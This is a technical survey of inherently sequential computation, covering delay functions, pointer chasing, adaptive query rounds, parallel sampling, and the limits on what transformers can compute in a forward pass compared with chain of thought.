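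Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, report that about 34 million processors with about a trillion units of memory could take a root faster than one processor. How much faster depends on how quickly the processors can communicate. A larger prime would block this particular attack, but they concluded that researchers don't yet have enough experience to know what attacks to look for, and advised against using verifiable delay functions in Ethereum for now. The attack speeds up each round, but the rounds must still be computed in order, as with the faster squaring that beat Rivest's forecast. The chain of rounds therefore remains deep, although the speed-up is unacceptable to a user who needs a precise delay.

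### Chains that nobody designed

Repeated squaring provides good evidence that a long chain of steps can resist speed-up even by very many parallel processors. Its designers published it in 1996, and although people have had a reason to attack it, no one has reported a way to skip squarings without knowing the factors of the modulus. This makes it useful for tasks that need a known number of serial steps, including tests of transformers.

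Whether repeated squaring is inherently sequential tells us little about other problems, because nobody has shown that it is P-complete. In 1995, Greenlaw and colleagues listed raising a number to a large power, modulo another number, as an open case. Deduction and planning might still be inherently sequential even if someone found a shortcut for repeated squaring. Conversely, a proof that NC is smaller than P would not show that repeated squaring is sequential.

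Designed chains also lack most of the features that make a team useful. Workers can do almost none of the work side by side, the final result is unknown until the end, and only one answer is correct. By contrast, someone looking for a route to a known destination can search from both ends, and someone packing boxes can accept any of many good packings.

The intermediate results of a designed chain are also deliberately impossible to guess. Suppose experts can list ten likely results for step 50 of some other 100-step chain. Ten workers can start on steps 51 to 100, one from each candidate, while another does the first half. If the list contains the true result, the team finishes in half the time. For a hash chain, the list would need close to 2^256 entries.

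## When each question depends on the last answer

Some tasks take a long time because the workers have to wait for answers. These may come from outside, as when a doctor adjusts a weekly dose, or from a function that the workers can use only as a black box. Theorists count the waits in adaptive rounds, which are batches of questions asked at once and chosen using all earlier answers.

Lower bounds on the number of adaptive rounds apply even to workers who can compute anything instantly, although most of these bounds assume that the number of questions per round is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

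### Searching an ordered list

Suppose someone is searching an ordered list of a million entries for an item, and each question compares the item with one entry. One question splits the list into two parts, and its answer shows which part contains the item. Nine questions split the list into ten parts.

| Questions per round | Rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
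| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

No method needs fewer rounds. The answers to *p* questions show only which of *p* + 1 parts contains the item, so *r* rounds can tell apart at most (*p* + 1)^*r* positions. Three questions per round cut the rounds from 20 to 10, but going from two rounds to one takes a thousand times as many questions per round.

A similar method works for any chain of yes-or-no questions. The team asks the first question, both possible second questions, all four possible third questions, and so on, all at the same time. Covering ten steps this way takes 1,023 questions. But if each answer can be any whole number from 1 to a million, covering two steps takes a million and one questions.

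### A chain split between two people

Ann and Ben each have a list of a million numbers between 1 and a million. Ann looks up entry 1 in her list. The number she finds is the position of the entry Ben looks up in his list, the number he finds is the position Ann looks up next, and so on. After ten look-ups, one of them must announce whether the last number is odd. Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser proposed this problem, called pointer chasing, in the 1980s to study how the number of messages affects the amount of communication.

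If Ann starts and each sends the number they just found, they need ten messages of 20 bits, or 200 bits in all. Allowing more messages would save little. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proves that the expected number of bits for *k* steps is at least proportional to *k* × log(*n*/*k*), however many messages they exchange. Ignoring the constant factor, this bound is 166 bits here.

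If Ann and Ben can send only nine messages, they need far more bits. Ben can use his first message to tell Ann which of his million entries are odd, which takes about a million bits. When it is her turn to send the ninth message, she knows which entry Ben would look up next and whether it is odd, so she can announce the answer without a tenth message.

Duris, Galil and Schnitger proved in 1984 that some such jump is unavoidable for protocols that make no random choices. For any fixed number of steps, a protocol with one message too few needs a number of bits proportional to *n* instead of log *n*. Yehudayoff's *Pointer chasing via triangular discrimination* (2016) surveys this result and later improvements. Nisan and Wigderson's *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (1993) showed that an exponential gap remains even if Ann and Ben may make random choices and occasionally give a wrong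 answer.

*Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof that protocols without random choices need at least *n*/8 bits, which is 125,000 bits here. It considers the case in which Ben has to speak first, which amounts to losing a message. Ben does not know which of his entries the chain will reach. A short message can make a few entries predictable, but it leaves most of them almost as uncertain as before, and Ann's first number points to one of the uncertain entries at least half the time. The chain is now one step shorter and there is one message fewer, but it is Ann's turn to speak and the next entry is in Ben's list. The same argument applies to each later message, until none are left and the answer is still a guess.

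Pointer doubling does not help here. In its first round, Ann would look up the number in Ben's list that each entry in her own list points to. Only one of these million look-ups matters, but nobody knows which, so Ben would have to send his whole list, which takes 20 million bits. Ann could then finish the chain alone.

Doubling does work when the machines can communicate more. Suppose 1,000 machines each hold a list of 1,000 numbers, the chain visits each machine once, and every machine can send one number to every other machine in each round. A machine can pass its whole list to another in two rounds by sending each entry through a different machine. All the machines can do this at the same time, so ten doublings combine the 1,000 lists in about 20 rounds. *CLIQUE HERE*, a study of such networks, considers this version of the problem because its definition looks sequential.

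When the chain is long, random choices reduce the number of extra bits needed to do without one message. Suppose Ann and Ben follow a chain of 1,000 steps. In Nisan and Wigderson's method, they pick 10,000 positions at random and tell each other their entries at those positions. Each step then has a 1% chance of reaching an entry that both of them know, so one of them can take two steps at once. The chance that this never happens is less than 1 in 20,000. The method takes about 420,000 bits, compared with 20,000 for the direct one. Mao, Yang and Zhang proved in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) that any method with one message too few needs at least about *n*/*k* + *k* bits, ignoring constants. For ten steps, that is about 100,000 bits. For 1,000 steps, it is only 2,000, so the bound does not show that doing without a message takes many extra bits in long chains.

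### Many trials at once

Optimisation is closer to experimental work. Suppose a laboratory wants to minimise the cost of a process with many adjustable settings. Each trial measures the cost for one combination of settings and how the cost changes nearby. The cost is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so the laboratory cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the lowest cost. But the cost may be non-smooth, with creases where the slope changes suddenly.

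The standard method, gradient descent, moves the settings slightly downhill after each trial. It takes about 1/ε² trials to get within ε of the lowest cost, if the settings lie in a ball of radius 1 and the slopes are not too steep. Getting within 0.1 takes about 100 trials.

Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) that running many trials at once hardly helps until the number of rounds reaches about √*d*, where *d* is the number of settings, ignoring logarithmic factors. Before then, no method that runs a polynomial number of trials per round improves on gradient descent by more than a constant factor. For example, with a trillion settings and a trillion trials per round, their theorem implies that for some cost functions, every trial in the first 500 rounds is very likely to be at least 0.011 above the lowest cost. Gradient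 descent gets within a constant factor of that gap with one trial per round.

The proof builds on a construction that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 1994. The function to be minimized is the largest of *N* quantities, each measuring how far the settings have moved in one of *N* hidden random directions. The directions are at right angles to one another, and reaching the minimum requires moving a little against all of them. A trial reveals only the direction whose quantity is the largest.

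When there are very many settings, a guess is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to a hidden direction, so the quantities for all the unknown directions are close to zero. Nemirovski subtracts a slightly larger amount from each successive quantity, enough to outweigh the small differences between them. A batch of trials therefore reveals at most one new direction, however many trials it contains.

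The subtracted amounts grow with the number of directions, so this construction works only up to about *d*^(1/3) rounds. Nemirovski's own theorem concerned settings that each vary separately within a fixed range. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds* (2021) gives his bound as about *d*^(1/3) × ln(1/ε) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues added another term to the cost. At almost all points far from the centre, this term is larger than the rest and gives almost no information about the hidden directions. Useful trials must then stay near the centre, where the differences are smaller and the subtracted amounts can be smaller. This extends the construction's range to √*d* rounds.

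Parallel trials do help after that, because the laboratory can run many trials around each point and average them, which smooths out the creases. To get within 0.0001 with a trillion settings, gradient descent takes about 100 million rounds, and a method by Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright takes about 10 million. The method of Bubeck and colleagues takes about 4.6 million, and they conjectured that no method does better in this range. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

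### Tasks that need few rounds

Other tasks need very few rounds, for reasons that have little to do with their size. Suppose a city wants to open 10,000 clinics on a million possible sites so that as many people as possible live near one. In each question, the planner asks how many people a given set of sites would serve. Each site adds less when the city has already chosen others, and functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. A greedy planner, who always picks the site that adds the most people, serves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many people as the best plan, but takes 10,000 rounds.

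*Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) reports that a method Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer published that year guarantees a share of 1/3 − ε in a number of rounds proportional to (log *n*)/ε. With ε = 0.05, that is about 400 rounds, ignoring constants. The method tests how much each site adds to random batches of other sites. If a random batch is good enough, the planner adds all of it. Otherwise, many sites add little, and the planner can discard them permanently because, with diminishing returns, they will never add more later.

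Balkanski and Singer also proved that no method can guarantee any fixed share in substantially fewer than log *n* rounds. With Aviad Rubinstein, they later showed that about log *n* rounds are enough for a share close to 63%. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) proves that the number of rounds needed keeps growing as the share gets closer to 63%.

Clinical trials can need even fewer rounds. Suppose doctors will treat a million patients with one of several drugs, and do not know which drug is best. Their regret is the total benefit that patients lose because some of them do not get the best drug. If the doctors see each result before treating the next patient, the regret in the worst case grows in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of patients. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how much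 it rises if results arrive in only a few batches. For a million patients and a fixed number of drugs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their bounds are:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With three batches, the doctors give all the drugs equally often to the first 2,700 patients and drop any that do clearly worse. They do the same with the remaining drugs up to patient 139,000, and everyone after that gets the drug with the best average result. A few batches are enough because drugs that are hard to tell apart differ only slightly, so giving the wrong one makes little difference to each patient.

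In general, about log log *T* batches are necessary and sufficient for the worst case, even if the doctors can adjust the batch sizes as results arrive. To also minimize the regret when one drug is clearly better, they need about log *T* batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that using more than a fixed multiple of log *T* batches reduces the regret by at most a constant factor.

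### Generating text in parallel

Most language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token based on the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anari, Gao and Rubinstein (2024), in *Parallel Sampling via Counting*, studied how many rounds this takes if the program can request many such probabilities in each round.

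If each question must contain the beginning of a text and ask for the next token, asking questions in parallel hardly helps in the worst case. Suppose the model always produces the same random sequence of a million bits. A question is useful only if the beginning it contains is correct, and a million questions in one round cover all possible continuations for only about 20 bits. Finding the sequence therefore takes about 50,000 rounds instead of a million, but the number of rounds still grows almost in proportion to the sequence's length.

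Some models can also predict the token at any position given the tokens at any set of other positions. For these, Anari, Gao and Rubinstein found a method that generates *n* tokens in about *n*^(2/3) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10,000 rounds for a million tokens. The program puts the positions in random order and guesses all the remaining tokens at once, using only the tokens fixed so far. In the next round, it checks each guess against the token it would have produced by generating them one at a time. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and repeats.

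Each position uses the same random number for the guess and the check, so its token changes only if the probabilities have changed enough. As the program fixes more tokens at random positions, the remaining tokens depend less on one another on average, and the guesses become more reliable. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, also checks guesses, but a smaller model makes them one after another.

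*Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (Anari, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of rounds to about √*n* by accepting or rejecting whole stretches of guesses at once. For a million tokens, √*n* is 1,000, but the bound also includes a factor of (log *n*)³, which is more than 2,000 at this length, so the result guarantees a gain only for much longer sequences. The same technique also takes about √*n* rounds with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

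Every method needs at least about *n*^(1/3) rounds for some models, even if it can fix tokens at any positions. The proof uses sequences whose positions belong to hidden groups, some of which obey more constraints than others. If a question fixes many tokens at random, it almost certainly violates the constraints on the most restricted group, so the method learns nothing about the others. If it fixes few, the less restricted groups look completely random. The method can therefore discover the groups only one at a time.

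### Commitments that constrain later ones

Hellerstein (2026) argues in *On the Complexity of Determinations* that some tasks are serial because of the commitments, or irreversible choices, they require. A task's determination depth is the fewest layers of commitments needed to reach a single valid outcome, where the order of commitments within a layer does not matter.

Suppose an organiser has three possible dates for a meeting, and one of them may become unavailable. She can rule out one date now, but she has to wait for news before choosing between the other two, because the one she kept might become unavailable. Hellerstein proves that in such cases, even unlimited computation between commitments cannot reduce the number of layers.

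In an example closer to writing, a writer must choose 100 words, one for each position, from a vocabulary of 10,000. For each position after the first, a random list gives the ten words that may follow each possible previous word. Choosing the words in order takes 100 layers and always produces a valid text. If the writer chooses two neighbouring words in the same layer, the pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid. With 98 layers, she must choose at least two neighbouring pairs this way, so she needs about a million candidate texts to have a good chance that one is valid. With 90 layers, she needs about 10³⁰.

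This bound assumes that the writer chooses a word without having seen the list for the word before it. If the workers can read all the lists, they can agree to always take the first permitted word. Each position then has a table that gives the next word for every possible previous word, and the method for running totals combines these tables in seven rounds. Hellerstein acknowledges that a strategy with full knowledge of a particular set of lists needs only one layer. The example is therefore serial because information is missing, as in pointer chasing, and not because choices are irrevocable. This information is missing in most language models, since the probabilities for the next token are available only after the model has run on the text before it.

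### Why the number of rounds varies

Even for the same task, the number of rounds can depend greatly on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a trader has a million goods and wants to ship as many as possible. Each item belongs to a category with a quota, but only a customs officer knows the categories and quotas. The trader can ask the officer about any set of goods.

If the officer says how many goods in the set could pass, one round is enough. The trader numbers the goods and asks about the first one, the first two, the first three and so on, all at the same time. She ships each item that raises the answer by one.

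If the officer says only whether the whole set could pass, the same questions reveal just the first item that exceeds a quota, because every longer set also contains it. Richard Karp, Eli Upfal and Avi Wigderson found a faster method in the 1980s for a general problem that includes this one. The trader divides the goods into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. She asks in parallel how far she can go through each block before exceeding a quota, counting the goods she has already accepted. If a whole block passes, she accepts it. If none does, she discards the first item that fails in each block, since the items before it in the same block can fill the quota instead. Repeating this with smaller blocks as fewer goods remain takes about 2,000 rounds.

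*Reducing Matroid Optimization to Basis Search* (2024) reports that, in general, their method takes about √*n* rounds with these yes-or-no questions, but a constant number with questions that return a count. They also proved that any method that asks a feasible number of yes-or-no questions per round needs at least about *n*^(1/3) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million goods, that is about 100 rounds.

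Another difference is whether early answers determine which questions are worth asking later. In the drug trial, the doctors know from the start what they may need to ask, and early results only tell them which drugs to stop testing. In pointer chasing, nobody knows which entry to look up tenth until they have read the ninth.

The worst cases in these proofs also hide random information, which nobody can guess. When answers are predictable, a team can guess them and ask a long batch of questions at once, choosing each question as if the earlier guesses were right. If each guess is right 90% of the time, a batch yields ten useful answers on average, and a chain of 100 questions takes about ten rounds. If guesses are right half the time, it takes about 50. All the questions after a wrong guess are wasted, which matters little for a computer but a great deal when each question is an expensive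 experiment.

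## What a transformer can compute without writing intermediate steps

Most current language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer runs through a fixed sequence of operations called a forward pass. The length of that sequence limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it writes anything.

### Wide and shallow

The model turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares the vector at each position with those at all earlier positions, turns the results into weights, and adds the weighted average of the earlier vectors to the vector at that position. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probabilities for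 the next token.

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time. For a text of 1,000 tokens, attention compares about 500,000 pairs of positions, and no comparison within a layer depends on the result of another. Each layer does depend on the output of the layer before it. A model with 32 layers therefore does a great deal of computation in one pass, but its longest chain of dependent steps is 32 layers long, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

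Each transformer layer itself involves several sequential steps if vectors are added in pairs, since averaging 1,000 vectors this way takes ten rounds. Circuits with majority gates, however, can add any number of short numbers in constant depth. Theorists therefore describe a forward pass with TC0, the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size.

### The TC0 bound

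Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it meets three conditions as the input length *n* grows:

- The number of layers stays the same.
- Every number in the computation has at most *c* × log *n* bits, for some constant *c*.
- The feedforward network can run with memory proportional to log *n*.

For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is 20, and 20 bits are just enough to store a position in the text.

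The proof mainly uses the fact that a vector with a fixed number of entries then has only polynomially many possible values. A table with polynomially many rows can hold any function of one or two such vectors, and AND and OR gates can check all the rows at once. Only the sum in attention involves all *n* positions, and majority gates can compute it. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a few layers of gates, so a fixed number of transformer layers becomes a circuit of constant depth. The harder part of the paper shows that one simple program can generate these circuits for every input length. Many earlier bounds, which *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) surveys, lacked this property or covered only simplified kinds of attention.

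The bound still holds with more precise numbers. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended it to numbers with polynomially many bits, which majority circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide, and to an idealised form of attention that does no rounding. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a model with a fixed number of layers also stays in TC0 if the size of its vectors, or the number of blank tokens it can use as scratch space, grows polynomially with *n*.

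These proofs assume that attention adds all the terms exactly and rounds only the total. Computers often round after each addition, and the order of the additions then matters. One common 16-bit format cannot represent 257, so a count that goes up by 1 and rounds each time gets stuck at 256. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that rounds like this and has a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0, so it cannot tell whether a long enough input has an odd number of 1s. With about log *n* bits and no exponents, the limit is again TC0. The paper leaves open whether TC0 still covers models that round after each addition but use ordinary floating-point numbers with log *n* bits.

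If the usual conjectures are true, no transformer that meets the three conditions can evaluate circuits, solve systems of linear equations or carry out deduction with two-condition rules on inputs of every length. Chiang gives two tasks near the limit of what such a transformer can compute. It can check whether a logical formula is correctly written, with all its brackets matched, but it can't work out whether the formula is true unless TC0 equals NC1, which nobody has ruled out.

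Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because parallel computation also makes it practical to train very large models. They add that the limits might even help a model learn.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is the standard example of a simple task that probably lies outside TC0. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can do it. Shuffles are also associative, so combining them in pairs reduces *n* shuffles to one in about log₂ *n* rounds. The question is whether TC0 circuits, whose gates can take many inputs, could do it in a constant number of rounds.

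A transformer can find the final state of some automata without computing each intermediate state. For example, to find the remainder when the sum of a million numbers is divided by 7, it can add all the numbers in one step and then take the remainder. This works because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. The same method doesn't work for a series of shuffles, because their order affects the result.

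In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing shuffles of five objects is as hard as evaluating any logical formula. His proof turns an AND gate into four shuffles. Let shuffle A move the cup at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let shuffle B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Someone does A, then B, then undoes A and then undoes B:

| Starting position of the cup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
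|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| After B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After undoing A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After undoing B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Every cup has moved. Now suppose that one input bit controls whether A and its undoing happen, and a second bit does the same for B. If the first bit is 0, only B and its undoing remain, and they cancel. The same happens with A if the second bit is 0. The cups therefore move exactly when both bits are 1, so the sequence computes the AND of the two bits.

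The result is again a shuffle that moves all five cups around a single cycle, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 5 to 4 and back to 1. Renumbering the positions turns any such cycle into any other, so the result can serve as an input to the next gate. Adding one fixed shuffle at the end gives a NOT gate. Each level of the formula makes the series at most four times as long, so a formula ten levels deep becomes at most about a million shuffles. Workers can write down all the shuffles at once because each depends on only one input bit.

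A constant-depth method for following the cups would therefore evaluate every formula in constant depth, and TC0 would equal NC1. With four cups or fewer, the construction fails because nesting it a few times always leaves every cup where it started. Constant-depth majority circuits can compose shuffles of four cups. Chiang notes that the same division holds for every finite automaton. Either a transformer with suitable position vectors can simulate it with a fixed number of layers, or its task is as hard as anything in NC1.

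### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought runs one forward pass for each token, and each pass can use everything written so far. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can evaluate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, if *T* grows at most polynomially with *n*.

The model writes the output of one gate per token. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input bits, and the feedforward network applies the gate. For the circuit of 12 NAND gates in the section on P-completeness, the model would write 12 bits. Each bit it writes is available in the first layer of the next pass, so the chain of gates can be as long as the model's text allows.

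This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the model, and it may need a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, built a single model that handles inputs of every length and simulates *T* steps of a Turing machine with *T* tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved. Attention retrieves the current contents of a tape cell from the last token written when the machine was at that cell. The model needs slightly unusual versions of attention and of normalisation, the rescaling that transformers apply to vectors before each operation. They concluded that with polynomially many tokens, such models can solve exactly the problems in P.

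A chain of thought is deep but narrow. 1,000 workers can evaluate a circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates in 1,000 rounds, but the gate-by-gate construction writes a million tokens because each pass adds only one bit to the text. Li and colleagues showed that a wider model can do more per token. If the vectors can grow polynomially, each token can be the output of a whole TC0 circuit that uses the input and all the earlier tokens. Even then, only one token carries the result of each pass forward.

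### How long the chain has to be

Very short chains add little in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a model that writes only about log *n* tokens can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues lowered this upper bound to TC0 for the kinds of rounding described above.

The argument is that a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the model writes 20 tokens and chooses each from only two options, so there are about a million possible chains. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether the model would have written every token, given the tokens before it. If the model always writes its most probable token, exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. Theorists would count a million copies of the model as feasible for an input of a million tokens.

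The same argument is much weaker for real vocabularies. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 20 tokens. This is still a fixed power of *n*, roughly the 17th, so the theorem holds. But nobody could build a circuit that large, so the theorem doesn't show that 20 tokens of reasoning are useless to an actual model.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot track the order of five cups through *n* shuffles by writing only O(log *n*) tokens. Writing down the order after each shuffle takes about *n* tokens.

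Some lower bounds on chain length do not rely on unproven conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one worker can simulate a model that writes *t* tokens in about (*n* + *t*)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. One worker can solve some problems in P in about *n*⁴ steps, but provably not much faster. For these problems, the chain must have at least about *n*² tokens, or about a million for an input of 1,000 tokens. One worker can also do the simulation with memory proportional to *t* + log *n*, so a problem that needs memory proportional to *n* needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to *n*.

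These bounds apply to the total work and memory of a chain, not its depth. A polynomial number of workers can still cut the number of rounds by a factor of about log *n* by trying many continuations at once, as in parallel text generation.

### Experiments from 2024

Li and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers trained from scratch. The four tasks were adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, composing permutations of five objects, repeated squaring, and evaluating circuits. The models used vectors with 512 entries and varied in their number of layers. The researchers trained each one on a million batches of 64 new examples.

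Some models learned to give the answer directly. Others learned to write the intermediate results first and then read them back. A third group learned to output the intermediate results alongside the input, without reading them back. This third condition tests whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more information during training.

On permutations, models that couldn't read back their intermediate results mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out a chain of intermediate results solved the task well. They also did best on repeated squaring and circuits, and their advantage was largest when the models had few layers. On modular addition, which the theory predicts a shallow model can do, models without a chain did well on sequences of moderate length.

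The results for repeated squaring are weak evidence about inherent depth because the task used prime moduli below 1,000. For a prime *p*, the powers of a number repeat every *p* − 1 multiplications, so anyone can use the shortcut that the maker of a time-lock puzzle gets from knowing the factors of *N*. The results for permutations show that these particular models failed to learn the task, and deeper models have since learned to compose hundreds of permutations in a single pass.

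### Layers that grow with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that, for any finite automaton, a transformer with 4 × log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, can process *n* symbols in one forward pass. It combines the symbols' tables much as in the method for running totals. With 32 layers it can process up to 64 symbols, and with 80 layers up to 262,144. The paper gives 107 symbols for 32 layers because it ignores the rounding.

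They then trained models on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects, using 60 of the 120 possible permutations. For each model, they recorded the longest sequence on which it got at least 95% of the answers right. The lengths in the table come from the two lines they fitted to their results.

| Layers | Entries per vector | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
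| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

Making the vectors eight times as long added about 20 permutations to the length of sequence a model could handle, while using four times as many layers multiplied that length by more than 13. The deepest models handled much longer sequences than the construction in the proof, which reaches only 16 symbols with 24 layers. At the fitted rate, a model would need about 32 layers to handle the longest sequences in the test, which had 1,024 permutations.

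For one-way streets, a transformer needs two layers for each matrix squaring described earlier, one for the ANDs and one for the ORs. The whole method takes 18 layers plus two per squaring, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places. The paper also gives a limit of 2.1 billion places for 80 layers, which it calls practically unbounded. But the method needs a blank token for each choice of three places, which is about two million tokens for 128 places and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

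### Loops, hidden states and diffusion

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times in one forward pass, which adds depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for automata also works in this form. It repeats one block of eight layers log₂ *n* times, then applies nine more layers, and it handles inputs of any length.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compares small models with and without looped layers. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer got 0% right, the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model got 100%. In a second task, the model had to follow a chain of 32 links back through a sequence of 256 letters. A single layer got 49% when used once and 99.5% when looped six times, while guessing would get 25%. Six passes cannot follow 32 links one at a time, so the model must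 have found a shortcut. One possibility is pointer doubling, which would need only five rounds to combine the links.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can simulate *T* written steps with *T* loops. Simulating loops with written steps is harder, because each written step passes only one token to the next, while each loop passes on the full vector at every position. A looped model can therefore update 1,000 intermediate results in one loop, while a model using chain of thought would have to write them out one at a time.

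TC^*k* is the class of problems that majority circuits of polynomial size solve in depth (log *n*)^*k*. A transformer that reasons in its hidden states by looping about (log *n*)^*k* times can solve exactly these problems, given polynomially many blank tokens and numbers of about log *n* bits. It can't solve more because each loop is itself a majority circuit of constant depth. It can solve all of them by simulating the circuits, with one blank token for each gate. In each loop, attention counts how many of each gate's inputs are 1, and the feedforward network compares the count with the gate's threshold. The wiring must be regular enough for the model to work it out from the positions.

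Together, the classes TC^*k* make up NC. If NC is smaller than P, no model that loops only (log *n*)^*k* times can do deduction with two-condition rules on inputs of every length, no matter how large the constant *k* is.

A diffusion language model starts from blank or random tokens and revises many positions in each forward pass. If the number of passes stays fixed, so does the depth, and the model remains in TC0. With log₂ *n* passes, it can in principle follow the cups through *n* shuffles, by writing the combined effects of groups of shuffles that double in size with each pass. A chain of thought with log₂ *n* tokens probably can't, because a fixed-depth circuit can try every possible chain of that length in parallel. The diffusion model runs the same number of passes but writes up to *n* tokens in each, so there are far too many possible texts for a circuit to try them all.

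### Bounds that need no conjecture

Most of the limits above depend on conjectures such as TC0 being smaller than NC1. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limits for transformers with more than one layer without relying on such conjectures. Their result covers decoders, in which each position can read only earlier positions. Nearly all current language models use this type of transformer.

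The problem is a series of look-ups. The text lists *L* tables in reverse order, from table *L* to table 1. A starting number and a list of code words follow the tables. The starting number selects an entry in table 1. The number in that entry and the first code word together select an entry in table 2, and so on up to table *L*.

A decoder with *L* + 1 layers and short vectors can solve this, because the last position can read the whole text and do one look-up per layer. Pointer doubling would be much faster, but it requires positions in table 1 to look up entries in table 2 while positions in table 2 look up entries in table 3. These positions can read the other tables, which come earlier in the text, but they can't determine which entry to read because the code words come at the end. In an encoder, every position can read the whole text, so doubling works and about log *L* layers are enough.

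Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with only *L* layers needs vectors whose size grows as a fixed power of *n* to solve the problem. A one-layer model that writes *L* tokens can solve it with short vectors, so this also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that chains of thought help.

The proof treats groups of positions as parties that exchange one round of messages per layer. As in pointer chasing, the difficulty comes from missing information when it would be useful, not from complicated computation. Proving a similar bound for encoders would require a breakthrough on ordinary majority circuits. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same argument to prove lower bounds on the width of decoders for a related problem.

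The theorem's conditions are far from practical. It applies only when a vector has at most *n*^(1/2^(4*L*)) bits in total. With vectors of 1,000 entries at 16 bits each, the text would have to be longer than 10⁶⁷ tokens for a one-layer model and 10^1,076 tokens for a two-layer model. The theorem also allows the number of layers to grow only very slowly, up to about log log *n*.

### One model of fixed size

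A language model in use has a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits and a limit on the length of its text, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. The complexity classes in these theorems don't limit what can be computed on a finite set of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out that a transformer might easily solve even the hard problems when *n* is small.

The theorems also treat the number of layers as a constant while log *n* grows without limit. At realistic sizes, the number of layers often exceeds log *n*. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a model with 100 layers has five layers for each doubling of the input length, enough for the automaton construction. Tasks like following the cups are therefore not out of reach for such a model, even if they lie outside TC0. A task whose shortest chain has thousands of steps is much harder, but nobody can prove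 that any particular problem in P needs such a chain.

Some results apply to a series of models rather than a single model. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), for example, defines a transformer family as one transformer for each input length, all generated by the same program. Showing that such a family solves a problem doesn't show that any single model solves it at every length. The constructions also prove only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in their 2023 paper. The upper bounds, however, apply to all weights, including those that training finds.

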